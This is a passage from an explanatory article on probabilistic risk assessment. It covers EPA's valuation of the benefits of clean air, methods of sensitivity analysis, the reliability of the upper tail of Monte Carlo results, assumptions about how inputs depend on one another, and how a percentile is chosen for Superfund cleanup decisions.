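The claim about cleaner air has some support in the 2006 answers. Expert L lowered the probability of a causal link from 99% to 75% below 10 µg/m³, and Expert K lowered the median estimate from 0.7% to 0.4% below 16 µg/m³. Two others made modest changes at low concentrations, and the remaining eight used the same estimate down to 4 µg/m³. These answers support giving a wider range for clean air, but not leaving out an estimate altogether. Even K, the most doubtful of the twelve, expected some deaths to be avoided on average.

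EPA also applied its argument only to the benefits of regulation, not to the costs. The final rule estimated what the regulation would cost industry but only listed the health effects, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*. Resources for the Future's *Ignoring the Benefits of Air Pollution Regulations* objects that cost estimates are also substantially uncertain, partly because nobody can predict what cheaper methods companies will find. It adds that EPA already had ways to report benefits as distributions, which would have addressed the complaint about false precision.

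Researchers outside the agency have continued to make such estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the air-quality benefits lost by repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. Bryan Hubbell, a former EPA analyst and one of its three authors, also co-wrote the 2008 paper on the twelve experts.

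## How do analysts find out which inputs drive the result?

EPA requires assessors to report sensitivity results, but it doesn't prescribe a technique. Appendix A of the Superfund guidance, *Sensitivity Analysis*, describes several and says it often makes sense to apply more than one. It sets no threshold for how strongly an input must affect the risk before it needs a distribution. The choice of technique can influence which data a manager pays for, because two methods can rank the same inputs in different orders.

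EPA illustrates the techniques with an invented workplace where people swallow a chemical in tap water and soil. The chemical causes a harm other than cancer, so the output is a hazard index, which is the dose divided by a reference dose. The level of concern is 1.

### Changing the point estimates

The simplest method is to calculate each exposure route's share of the total. For a highly exposed worker, EPA gets an index of 1.02 from water and 0.15 from soil, so water accounts for 87%. If a route contributes less than about 5%, the assessor may be able to leave its inputs fixed.

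EPA's numbers contain two errors. It lists a soil concentration of 90 milligrams per kilogram, which would give soil a share of 6%, but the published share of 13% requires a concentration of 200 milligrams per kilogram. It also assumes the worker swallows 100 grams of soil a day, a thousand times as much as the biologist at the wildlife refuge. With a realistic intake, soil's share would be negligible.

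To compare individual inputs, an assessor can change one of them and calculate a sensitivity ratio, which economists call an elasticity:

sensitivity ratio = [(Y₂ − Y₁) / Y₁] / [(X₂ − X₁) / X₁]

X₁ and Y₁ are the original input and output, and X₂ and Y₂ are the values after the change. If water intake at the well from the first section rises by 5%, from 2 to 2.1 litres, the risk also rises by 5%, so the ratio is 1. The other inputs in the numerator of the exposure equation also have a ratio of 1, because the risk is proportional to each of them. Body weight is in the denominator, so its ratio is −1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the fractional change. This ratio is −0.95 for a 5% increase and −0.67 for a 50% increase, so it depends on the size of the change the assessor chooses.

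The ratio doesn't account for how much an input could plausibly change. Exposure frequency and concentration at the well both have a ratio of 1, but frequency can rise by only about 4%, from 350 days a year to 365, while the concentration could be anywhere in a hundredfold range if nobody has tested the water. EPA concludes that sensitivity ratios are best for finding the dominant exposure routes. They can be more informative about individual inputs in complex models, such as one where the output depends on the square of an input, which gives a ratio of about 2.

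A sensitivity score corrects part of the problem by multiplying the ratio by a measure of spread. This is usually the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, but it can also be the range divided by the mean. To calculate the score, the assessor needs some information about each input's distribution but doesn't need to run a simulation.

### Using the simulated results

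After a Monte Carlo run, an analyst can plot one input against the risk, with a dot for each pass. In EPA's example, the dots for water intake rise along a visible line, while the dots for soil intake form a shapeless cloud. These scatter plots can also reveal curved relationships. If the risk is high at both ends of an input's range and low in the middle, the correlation may be zero even though the input strongly affects the risk.

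The Pearson correlation measures how closely the dots follow a straight line:

r = covariance of X and Y / (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of Y)

It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the output's variance that a straight line explains. The Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values, so it measures whether the output tends to rise with the input, along a line or a curve. Without ties, its formula is

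r_s = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between the ranks of the input and output in one pass, and n is the number of passes.

The table compares the techniques for six of EPA's inputs. EPA calculated the ratios by increasing each input by 50%, except for exposure frequency, which it raised to its maximum of 365 days.

| Input | Coefficient of variation | Sensitivity ratio | Sensitivity score | Pearson | Spearman |
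|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap-water intake | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Fraction absorbed from water | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Body weight | 0.16 | −0.67 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Exposure frequency | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fraction absorbed from soil | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Exposure duration | 2.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Exposure frequency has the highest ratio but explains only about 3% of the variance. Exposure duration varies the most but has no effect, because for harms other than cancer EPA averages the dose over the period of exposure, so the duration cancels out. The scores give nearly the same ranking as the correlations and take much less work to calculate. The two correlations rank different inputs first. EPA says this is probably because the water intake distribution has a long upper tail, and its occasional very high values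 affect the Pearson correlation more than the rank correlation.

Some commercial software reports a "contribution to variance", which it calculates by squaring the Spearman correlations and rescaling them to add up to 100%. In this example, the fraction absorbed from water gets 48% and water intake gets 40%. These percentages can be quite different from the inputs' shares of the variance in the risk itself.

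Multiple regression handles all the inputs together by fitting the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + error

to the simulated results. Multiplying each coefficient by the ratio of standard deviations, s_X / s_Y, removes the units so that the analyst can compare inputs. R², the share of the output's variance that the whole equation explains, shows whether a linear equation is a good description of the model. The analyst can also refit the equation without one input and see how much of the explained variance disappears. For a model that multiplies its inputs, it helps to take logarithms first.

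None of these methods can detect the effect of an input that stayed fixed in the simulation, like the soil concentration at the wildlife refuge. To rank uncertain quantities, an analyst can apply the same methods to the outer loop of a two-dimensional simulation. In one EPA example, the average soil concentration accounted for more than half of the uncertainty in the 95th percentile of risk. Increasing the number of soil samples from 25 to 50 narrowed the 90% interval for that percentile from 1–22 in a million to 1.2–9.5 in a million. EPA assumed the extra samples would have the same mean and spread as the first 25.

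### Shares of variance

When a result is the product of independent lognormal inputs, an analyst can calculate each input's importance without a simulation, because the variances of the inputs' logarithms add. Suppose the logarithms of three inputs have standard deviations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Their variances are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.09, for a total of 0.98, so the inputs account for about 65%, 26% and 9% of the total.

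These shares are a better guide to research spending than the sensitivity ratios, which are all 1. Halving the first input's standard deviation would reduce the total variance from 0.98 to 0.50, while learning the exact value of the third would reduce it only to 0.89. This assumes the spread is uncertainty. At the well, water intake accounts for about 85% of the variance in the logarithm of risk and body weight for the rest, but all of that spread is variability.

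Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced, extend this idea to models that are not simple products or sums. The first-order index of an input is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate an input's first-order sensitivity index, analysts fix the input at one value and average the output over all the other inputs. They repeat this for many values of the input, then divide the variance of those averages by the output's total variance. For independent inputs, the index is the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if the input were fixed. A total index also includes the input's interactions, which occur when changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

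| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Sensitivity ratio | Share of variance in log risk | First-order index for risk | Total index for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 65% | 54% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 9% | 6% | 14% |

The first-order indices add up to 77%. Interactions account for the other 23%, since a high value of one input adds more risk when the others are also high. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every input involved. The interactions disappear on a logarithmic scale, so analysts who report variance shares have to state which scale they used.

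Sobol indices can require a very large number of model runs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) calculated them for a ten-input model of how materials respond to strain. One input alone explained about 70% of the variance, and its interactions with two others explained 6% and 3%. The benchmark was a direct calculation with two million runs. The researchers got matching results from 1,000 runs by training an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and analysing the emulator instead.

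The indices also assume that inputs are independent. If heavier people drink more water, the two inputs share part of the variance, and the usual decomposition no longer holds. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values here, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. To find an input's share, the analyst calculates how much more variance each group of other inputs explains when that input is added, then takes a weighted average. The shares add up to the total variance.

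### The middle and the tail

An input that explains most of the ordinary differences in risk may have little to do with the highest risks. In a hypothetical town, everyone faces some risk from drinking water, with a median of 5 in a million and a log-standard deviation of 0.5. One resident in fifty also eats contaminated fish, which adds 50 in a million.

The median and the 95th percentile depend almost entirely on water. The 95th percentile is about 13 in a million. The 99th is about 55 in a million, and everybody at that level eats the fish. If they stopped, the 99th percentile would fall to about 16 in a million but the 95th would fall only to 11, so a manager who wanted to protect the most exposed people would start with the fish.

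Different measures of importance rank water and fish in opposite orders here. Squared and rescaled Spearman correlations are 94% for water and 6% for fish, because eating fish changes the ranks of only a few people. But water accounts for only 16% of the variance in risk and fish for 84%, because extreme values contribute heavily to variance.

EPA suggests sorting the simulated risks and repeating the sensitivity analysis on those above a cutoff such as the 90th percentile. An analyst can also compare each input's distribution among the high-risk results with its distribution among the rest, a technique called Monte Carlo filtering. EPA advises caution with goodness-of-fit tests for this comparison, because a simulation has so many passes. In EPA's workplace example, the inputs ranked the same at the high end as overall.

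### The case against one at a time

Analysts often vary one input at a time and show the results in a tornado diagram, a chart with one horizontal bar for each input and the longest bar at the top. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes two advantages of this approach. If only one input changes, any change in the output must come from that input. A complex model is also less likely to crash when most inputs stay at values known to work.

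But varying inputs separately can greatly understate the range of possible results. If a model multiplies three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, changing one at a time gives outputs from half to twice the central estimate. Changing all three together gives outputs from one eighth of that estimate to eight times it.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, make a geometric argument against the practice. Picture the possible combinations of three inputs as a cube with sides of length 1, and the central estimate as the point in the middle. Moving one input to its limit leads to the centre of a face, never to a corner. All the points an analyst can reach this way are inside a sphere that touches the faces, which fills about 52% of the cube. For k inputs, the corresponding fraction is

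π^(k/2) / [2^k Γ(k/2 + 1)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With ten inputs the fraction is about 0.0025, so more than 99.75% of the space is outside the sphere. Even this is generous, because the analyst only moves along the lines that run from the centre to the faces.

The argument shows how little of the space an analyst explores, but not how wrong the conclusions are. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, the analyst can predict the results at the corners from the separate effects. The exposure equation for a single route has this property on a logarithmic scale. When a model's interactions are unknown, an analyst can't tell whether this prediction is reliable without trying some combinations of inputs.

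Morris screening is a fairly cheap way to do that. The computer starts at a random combination of inputs, changes one input by a step Δ, and records the elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x₁, …, x_k)] / Δ

The computer then changes the next input from the new position, and continues until it has changed each one once. With k inputs, this takes k + 1 runs, so ten paths through a ten-input model take 110. The analyst plots the average size of each input's effects against their spread. An input with a small average and a small spread is probably unimportant. A large spread means the input's effect depends on the starting point, because the response is curved or the input interacts with others. *Modelling the Role of Nitric Oxide in Cerebral Autoregulation* (2015) proposes a variation in which the computer returns to the starting point after each change, which takes the same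 number of runs and is simpler to set up.

### What published analyses do

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 fields. Of these, 34% varied one input at a time and 41% used a global method, which explores the whole range of the inputs. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear method. Varying one input at a time is justified if the model is linear, but the reviewers could confirm this in only 7% of the papers. At least 61% used nonlinear models.

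The use of global methods differed widely between fields. More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used them, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. Of 78 environmental science papers, 31 used global methods and 22 varied one input at a time, according to the 2017 preprint of the review. In medicine, researchers often ran a full Monte Carlo simulation but ranked the inputs with a tornado diagram, even though the simulation already contained the data for a better ranking.

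The review's evidence does not fully support its title. The reviewers classified methods without rerunning the models, so they measured how often researchers use a weak method, not how often that method ranks inputs incorrectly. They also counted scatter plots and regression as global methods. By that standard, EPA's Tier 2 techniques are global methods, but its sensitivity ratios are not.

Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) found similar habits in finance. Their review, *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, examined 131 papers that value flexibility in investments, such as the right to delay a project. These papers relied heavily on changing one input at a time and rarely used global methods. The review also points out that a Monte Carlo simulation is not in itself a global sensitivity analysis, because analysts still have to relate the outputs to the inputs.

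Lack of training explains some of this, but Saltelli and colleagues also suggest that modellers may want to avoid showing clients a very wide range of results. Varying all the inputs together may produce such a range, which tempts modellers to narrow the input ranges. A reviewer therefore has to check those ranges as well as the method.

### Values, shapes and structures

"Sensitivity" can mean how the result responds to an input's value, to the shape of the input's distribution, or to the structure of the model. The techniques above mostly address values. They take the distributions and the equation as given, so even a complete set of Sobol indices can be misleading if either is wrong.

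Analysts test a distribution's shape by rerunning the simulation with a plausible alternative. In EPA's example, replacing a lognormal distribution with a beta changes the 95th percentile of risk by a factor of ten, which would call for further work. The shape can also change the sensitivity results. Suppose an analyst adds the untested well's concentration, from 0.001 to 0.1 mg/L, to the simulation of water intake and body weight. Concentration accounts for about 82% of the variance in log risk if its distribution is log-uniform, and about 67% if it is uniform over the same range. It ranks first in both cases, so here the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

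To test a model's structure, analysts have to build another model. EPA's first guiding principle is that assessors should examine plausible alternatives and see whether they change the middle or the tails of the output. For the well, an obvious alternative would include the vapour people breathe in the shower. If the vapour exposed everybody to as much of the chemical as drinking another litre a day (an invented figure), the share of people with a risk above 10 in a million would rise from about 18% to about two thirds. Analysing the original inputs could not have revealed this, because the original equation has no term for vapour.

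An analyst can include the choice of model in the simulation as a switch that selects one equation or the other on each pass, then calculate the switch's share of the variance as for any other input. This makes structural uncertainty easy to compare with the other sources of uncertainty, but it has the same drawbacks as mixing rival surrogate studies in one run. It also covers only the structures somebody has thought of.

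## How far can the extreme values of a Monte Carlo result be trusted?

A Monte Carlo result is least reliable at the upper end of the risk curve, which is the part that matters most to a regulator. Some of the error arises because the computer makes a limited number of draws, and a longer run reduces this sampling error. The rest comes from the analyst's assumptions about the shapes of the input distributions and how the inputs vary together, which more draws cannot correct.

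### Sampling error

One result in 1,000 exceeds the 99.9th percentile. A run of 1,000 draws therefore has on average one result above the true value, and about 37% of such runs have none. The standard error of a percentile is approximately

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n] / f(q)

where p is the percentile as a fraction, q its value, n the number of draws, and f(q) the height of the output's density curve at q. The square root gives the error in the share of draws below q, and dividing by the density turns it into an error in the value. The density is low in the tail, so a small error in the share becomes a large error in the value.

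Suppose a model multiplies three independent lognormal inputs, and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the standard error of each estimated percentile as a percentage of that percentile's value.

| Draws | 95th percentile | 99th | 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

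The 26% is rough, because the formula works poorly with so few draws in the tail. Analysts can also get a confidence interval by counting down from the largest result. With 10,000 draws, the true 99.9th percentile lies between the 4th and 17th largest results about 96% of the time, whatever the shape of the output distribution. In this example, those two results are typically about 19 and 13 times the median, and the true percentile is 14.5 times the median.

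Besides longer runs and recorded seeds, EPA suggests repeating the simulation with several non-overlapping sequences of random numbers. It also recommends Latin hypercube sampling for complex models or when computing time is short. This method divides each input distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each slice, so every run covers both ends of every input. It helps less with extreme percentiles of the output, because it still pairs the inputs at random and a very high risk usually requires several inputs to be high at once.

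A longer run can also expose a bad assumption. In the well example, the bell curve for body weight has no lower limit, so ten million draws would include about 30 people with negative weights. In a much longer run, one simulated person would weigh only a few grams. Because the equation divides by weight, that person could add more to the variance of the risks than everybody else combined. The variance would never settle on a value unless the analyst cut off the distribution at a plausible weight.

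### Inputs that rise together

Now suppose the three lognormal inputs tend to rise and fall together, and their logarithms jointly follow a normal distribution. The table gives the upper percentiles of their product as multiples of its median.

| Correlation between the logarithms of each pair | 95th percentile | 99th | 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.2 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 11 | 24 |
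| 0.5 | 7.5 | 17 | 44 |
| 1 (moving together exactly) | 11.8 | 33 | 103 |

On a logarithmic scale, the variances of independent inputs add, so the product has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √3, or 0.87. If the inputs move together exactly, the standard deviations themselves add, to 1.5. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median on this scale. It is therefore about 15 times the median if the inputs are independent (e^(3.09 × 0.87)) and about 103 times the median if they move together exactly (e^(3.09 × 1.5)).

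Assuming that the inputs move together, rather than independently, raises the 95th percentile by a factor of 2.8 and the 99.9th by a factor of 7. By comparison, the sampling error in the 99.9th percentile from 10,000 draws is only about 8%. If the level of concern were 15 times the median risk, about 1 person in 1,000 would have a risk above it if the inputs were independent, compared with more than 35 in 1,000 if they moved together. Even a billion draws, which would make the result very precise under either assumption, could not be used to determine which assumption is right.

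EPA says it is particularly important to consider relationships between input variables when the analysis focuses on the high end. But *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) pointed out that most software packages assumed independence by default. An analyst could therefore assume independence without noticing.

### Zero correlation is not independence

Even a measured correlation of zero doesn't justify assuming independence, because correlation measures an average tendency and opposite tendencies can cancel out. Suppose a model multiplies two lognormal inputs, each with a log-standard deviation of 0.5. Their logarithms are perfectly positively correlated in half the population and perfectly negatively correlated in the other half, so the overall correlation is zero. The 95th percentile of the product is 3.6 times the median, compared with 3.2 times if the inputs were independent,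 and the 99.9th percentile is 18 times the median instead of 9.

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give an example with two quantities that are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. They paired the numbers in ten ways, all with a correlation of about zero, and added each pair. The probability of a sum below 14 ranged from zero to almost 30%. Across all uncorrelated pairings, it could be as high as 40%.

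A full description of how two inputs vary together requires a copula, a function that combines their separate distributions into a joint one:

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

F(x) is the probability that the first input is no greater than x, G(y) is the same for the second input and y, and H(x, y) is the probability that both are true. The copula, C, combines F(x) and G(y) into H(x, y), and for independent inputs it multiplies them. Clemen and Reilly (1999) demonstrate how to use the normal copula, which describes the dependence between variables that jointly follow a bell curve, in decision and risk models. The choice of copula affects how often both inputs are extreme together. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, about 5% of the people in the top 0.1% for one input are also in the top 0.1% for the other. If the inputs instead move together exactly in half the population and are independent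 in the other half, the correlation between their logarithms is still 0.5, but about 50% of the people in the top 0.1% for one input are also in the top 0.1% for the other.

When data are lacking, EPA advises trying a range of assumed dependencies. Many analysts would do this by varying the correlation coefficient, but Ferson notes that even trying every value from −1 to 1 does not generally cover all possible results, which weakens EPA's advice.

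### The shape of an input

An analyst may know an input's mean and variance well and still be wrong about its extreme values. All three distributions below have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution | 95th percentile | 99th | 99.9th | 99.99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Lognormal | 2.8 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 15.6 |
| Pareto | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10.2 | 26.6 |

In a Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value, more slowly than in the other two distributions. The Pareto has the lowest 95th percentile in the table and the highest 99.99th, so an analyst who checked only the 95th would think it was the least dangerous of the three.

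EPA's appendix on *Sensitivity Analysis* mentions the gamma and lognormal as distributions that may be equally plausible for an input. There is often too little data to choose between them. For example, a sample of 50 measurements has only about a 5% chance of including any value above the true 99.9th percentile.

### How much do these errors matter in practice?

Some researchers found that analysts could often ignore correlation between inputs. *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty* (Smith, Ryan and Evans, 1992) gives formulas to help analysts decide when this is safe for normal and lognormal inputs with linear correlations. *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* (Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg, 1995) reports the results of adding, multiplying and dividing pairs of inputs with normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions. Correlation had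 a relatively small effect overall, while changing the distributions could have a large one.

These findings are compatible with the tables above. If a model multiplies two lognormal inputs with log-standard deviations of 0.3, a correlation of 0.3 between their logarithms raises the 95th percentile by only about 10% and the 99.9th by about 20%. But results for two inputs don't carry over to long chains. When a model multiplies k similar inputs, a correlation of ρ between every pair of logarithms multiplies the variance of the log result by

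1 + (k − 1)ρ

With a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.2 for two inputs and 2.8 for ten. If each of the ten has a log-standard deviation of 0.5, ignoring the correlation understates the 95th percentile by a factor of almost 6 and the 99.9th by a factor of 27.

Ferson and colleagues complain that risk analysts have applied the advice of Smith and colleagues too broadly. They say the advice was about estimates of averages, whereas risk analysts usually care more about the tails. They also object that real models are often nonlinear and that a correlation coefficient can't describe complicated relationships.

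The choice of simulation method can also have a large effect at a real site. Ted Simon of EPA's Atlanta office applied four probabilistic methods to data from the Sangamo Weston/Lake Hartwell Superfund site and got high-end risks ranging from 200 to 3,300 in a million (*Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, 1999). Microexposure modelling gave the lowest estimate. All four estimates were above EPA's usual range of 1 to 100 in a million, so the disagreement would not necessarily have changed a decision to act.

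### Ferson's critique

Ferson objects more broadly that Monte Carlo analysis needs precise distributions for its inputs and a precise account of how those inputs depend on each other, which analysts seldom have. They fill the gaps with assumptions, and the result looks more certain than the evidence justifies.

In one of his examples, A is between 0.2 and 0.4, B is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. He asked members of an email list for risk analysts to describe the product AB. Of the 55 who replied, about two thirds gave the range from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third recommended a probabilistic approach, usually a simulation with uniform inputs. Such a simulation has the same limits but makes middle values more likely than those at the ends, although nothing in the problem supports this.

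In another example, A and B are lognormal with medians of 2 and 5 and coefficients of variation of 0.1 and 0.2, and the limit for their product is 14. The probability of exceeding the limit is 6.5% if A and B are independent and about 13% if they move together exactly. With no information about dependence, it could be anywhere from zero to 25%. The probability can be higher than 13% because more products exceed 14 when very high values of one input accompany only moderately high values of the other. Moving together exactly pairs the highest values of A with the highest values of B, which produces a few products far above 14.

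Ferson also warns against running a simulation backwards, which analysts may try when they calculate cleanup levels. If C = A × B and an analyst knows the distributions of A and C, drawing A and C independently and calculating B = C / A gives the wrong distribution for B, because C depends on A. Suppose A and B are independent, and the log-standard deviations of A and C are 0.10 and 0.20. The log-standard deviation of B should be √(0.20² − 0.10²), or 0.17, but the simulation gives √(0.20² + 0.10²), or 0.22. Multiplying that B by A would not reproduce the original C.

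The critique assumes that probabilities in risk analysis should be frequencies. Ferson acknowledges that most theorists instead treat probability as degree of belief. On that view, a uniform distribution can honestly describe what an analyst thinks about A. He replies that public health decisions shouldn't depend on an analyst's beliefs, and that calculating with them produces only "a formal calculation of suspicions". The examples about dependence are harder to dismiss by appealing to degrees of belief, because an analyst who uses them still needs a reason to believe that two inputs are independent.

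### Bounds without a dependence assumption

*Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) argues that worst-case analysis is strongly biased and that Monte Carlo analysis can be too optimistic when the analyst has no information about correlations. One alternative is to calculate the full range of results that the evidence allows.

For two events with probabilities a and b, the Fréchet bounds are

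max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, a + b)

Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens, which sets the upper limit on the probability of both. The lower limit is above zero only if the two probabilities add up to more than 1, because the events must then overlap.

Ferson and colleagues give an example of two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. If the events are independent, the probability that both happen is 0.29 × 0.22, or about 0.064, and the probability that at least one happens is about 0.45. Without that assumption, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0 to 0.22, and the probability of at least one could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.51. If the analyst knows only that neither event makes the other less likely, the probability that both happen is between 0.064 and 0.22.

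The differences are much larger for rare events and long chains of events. If two safety devices fail with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the probability that both fail is 2 in a million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as 1,000 in a million if one cause disables both. If six steps each have a probability of one half, the probability that all six happen is 1.6% if they are independent and could be anywhere from 0 to 50% if they are not.

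A probability box extends this approach to whole distributions. It is a pair of cumulative curves with the true curve somewhere between them. Suppose A is between 0.2 and 0.3, and B is lognormal with a median of 5 and a coefficient of variation of 0.2. Multiplying every value of B by 0.2 gives one edge of the box for AB, and multiplying by 0.3 gives the other. The probability that AB is below 1 is then between about 2% and 50%. Ferson reports that a Monte Carlo run with a uniform distribution for A gives about 15%, which is within that range but doesn't show how wide it is.

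When both inputs have distributions and their dependence is unknown, the calculation applies the Fréchet bounds at every point on the curves. A simpler argument gives an upper limit for the three lognormal inputs at the start of this section. If each input is divided by its median, the product can exceed a value k only if at least one input exceeds the cube root of k. The probability that at least one does is at most three times the probability that a single input does. The 99.9th percentile of the product is therefore at most about 165 times the product of the medians, compared with 15 times if the inputs are independent and 103 times if they move together exactly.

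### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The main objection is that such bounds are often too wide to support a decision. Ferson and colleagues concede that bounds without any dependence assumption are generally much wider than those under independence. Partial information about dependence may not help much. In their example with whole numbers from 1 to 25, knowing that the correlation was exactly zero did not narrow the bounds in the tails at all.

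If the concentration in the untested well is between 0.001 and 0.1 mg/L, the share of people with a risk above 10 in a million could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 99%. That range is useless to a manager whose level of concern is 10 in a million. But almost nobody has a risk above 1,000 in a million even at the highest concentration, so a manager concerned only about risks above that level could stop the analysis there.

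Bounds can also show which assumption needs checking. Ferson and colleagues analysed a fault tree for a pressure tank with six components. If the components fail independently, the probability that the tank ruptures is 35 in a million each time it is used. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability ranges from 30 to 140 in a million. Most of the increase comes from the possibility that a pressure switch fails together with the parts that should shut the system down when the switch fails. When the analysts assumed that these failures were only weakly correlated, the probability returned to about 35 in a million, even though they still made no assumption about some of the other relationships. An engineer could therefore concentrate on whether a fire, a flood or a manufacturing fault might disable the switch and its backups together.

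Bounds don't show which values inside them are plausible. The upper bound may require a pattern of dependence among the inputs that nobody would expect to find in nature, and a manager who always acted on it would repeat the excessive caution that Monte Carlo analysis was supposed to reveal. An analyst would do better to calculate the bounds alongside an ordinary simulation. If both bounds lead to the same decision, the analyst can ignore dependence. Otherwise, the decision relies on an assumption about dependence that the analyst should defend or test.

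Ferson has continued to promote these methods, including in a December 2022 talk on using them with hardly any data. *Public presentations by Scott Ferson* also lists a talk on satellite collisions, in which he warns of "false confidence", meaning that a standard analysis can label a dangerous situation safe. Suppose two satellites will collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate puts them on a direct collision course. If the tracking error has a standard deviation of 100 metres in each direction across their path, the calculated probability of a collision is about 0.5%. If it is 1,000 metres, the probability falls to about 0.005%, so less accurate tracking makes a collision look about a hundred times less likely.

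Someone who treats probability as degree of belief can reply that the lower figure is correct given the poorer data, because when tracking is this poor, most satellites that appear to be on a collision course will miss. But an operator who moves a satellite only when the probability exceeds 0.01% would then leave it in place because the tracking was bad. An analysis with bounds would not rule out the collision, but it would raise an alarm at almost every close approach.

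## Which percentile of the risk distribution decides a cleanup?

A simulation gives a Superfund manager a distribution of risks, and the manager has to choose which percentile to compare with the level of concern. That percentile represents the person with the reasonable maximum exposure, whom an assessor making a point estimate would describe by choosing the inputs. EPA recommends a percentile between the 90th and 99.9th, starting from the 95th.

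The range comes from EPA's 1992 exposure guidelines, which treated the 99.9th percentile as a bounding estimate, a figure high enough to say that no real exposure exceeds it. The source EPA cites for the 95th percentile is a 1997 report by a presidential and congressional commission on risk.

The table uses an invented distribution from EPA's guidance and a goal of 1 in a million. The last column assumes that risk is proportional to concentration.

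| Percentile | Risk per million | Cut in concentration needed to meet the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.41 | None |
| 90th | 0.92 | None |
| 95th | 1.2 | 17% |
| 99th | 1.8 | 44% |
| 99.9th | about 3.0 | about two thirds |

EPA gives the first four risks. The fifth comes from a lognormal curve, which fits the other four well. The site meets the goal if the manager uses the 90th percentile and fails if the manager uses the 95th, although about 8% of the population has a risk above 1 in a million in either case. EPA would probably not clean up this site, because it generally takes no action when the risk at the reasonable maximum exposure is below 100 in a million, unless the site violates an environmental standard or harms wildlife. But the same problem arises whenever the level of concern falls between the risks at two percentiles that a manager could reasonably choose.

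### Moving up or down the range

EPA lets the manager choose a lower percentile, such as the 90th, if there is enough site data to show that cautious inputs have probably made the estimates too high. If the estimates may be too low, or are very uncertain, the manager can go up to the 98th or 99th. EPA gives no formula for this choice and strongly recommends consulting the site's risk assessor.

Sometimes the default data don't fit the site. Railway workers may spend only 100 days a year at a site where the assessor has assumed the national default of 250. An assessor who tests only fish fillets will underestimate the risk to people who also eat the organs, if a metal collects there. Blood or urine tests can show whether people have absorbed as much of a chemical as the model predicts. The toxicity value may already protect the most sensitive people, or it may come from studies of healthy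 workers and be a poor guide to the risk for children.

In one of EPA's examples, a simulation of a heavy metal in residential soil gives cancer risks that overlap the regulatory range. The soil sampling was well designed, the body absorbs little of the metal in this form, grass covers all the yards, and tests of residents found normal levels of it. But the two most influential inputs came from national data. EPA concludes that the simulation probably overstates the risk, so the manager could use the 95th percentile or lower.

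Changing the percentile is a crude way to correct for such problems. In the table above, moving from the 95th percentile to the 90th lowers the risk by 23%, and moving to the 99th raises it by 50%. But assuming 250 days of exposure instead of 100 makes the estimated risk 2.5 times too high, so it would be better to correct the input. The size of the adjustment also depends on how much people differ, not on how wrong the estimate might be. If everybody near a well weighed about the same and drank the same amount, the 99th percentile would be barely higher than the 90th, even if the contamination data were poor.

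A percentile also depends on which people the assessor counts. In the hypothetical town where a few residents eat contaminated fish, the 95th percentile risk is 13 in a million. A manager who looked only at that figure and had a level of concern of 20 in a million would take no action, even though every fish eater's risk is above 20 in a million. EPA addresses this by treating a highly exposed or sensitive group as a separate population with its own percentiles.

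For most wildlife, the aim is to keep the local population stable, not to protect every animal. But assessors seldom know how many animals must survive for that, so EPA recommends using the upper end of the distribution here as well. For endangered species, it recommends the highest practicable percentile.

### From a percentile to a cleanup goal

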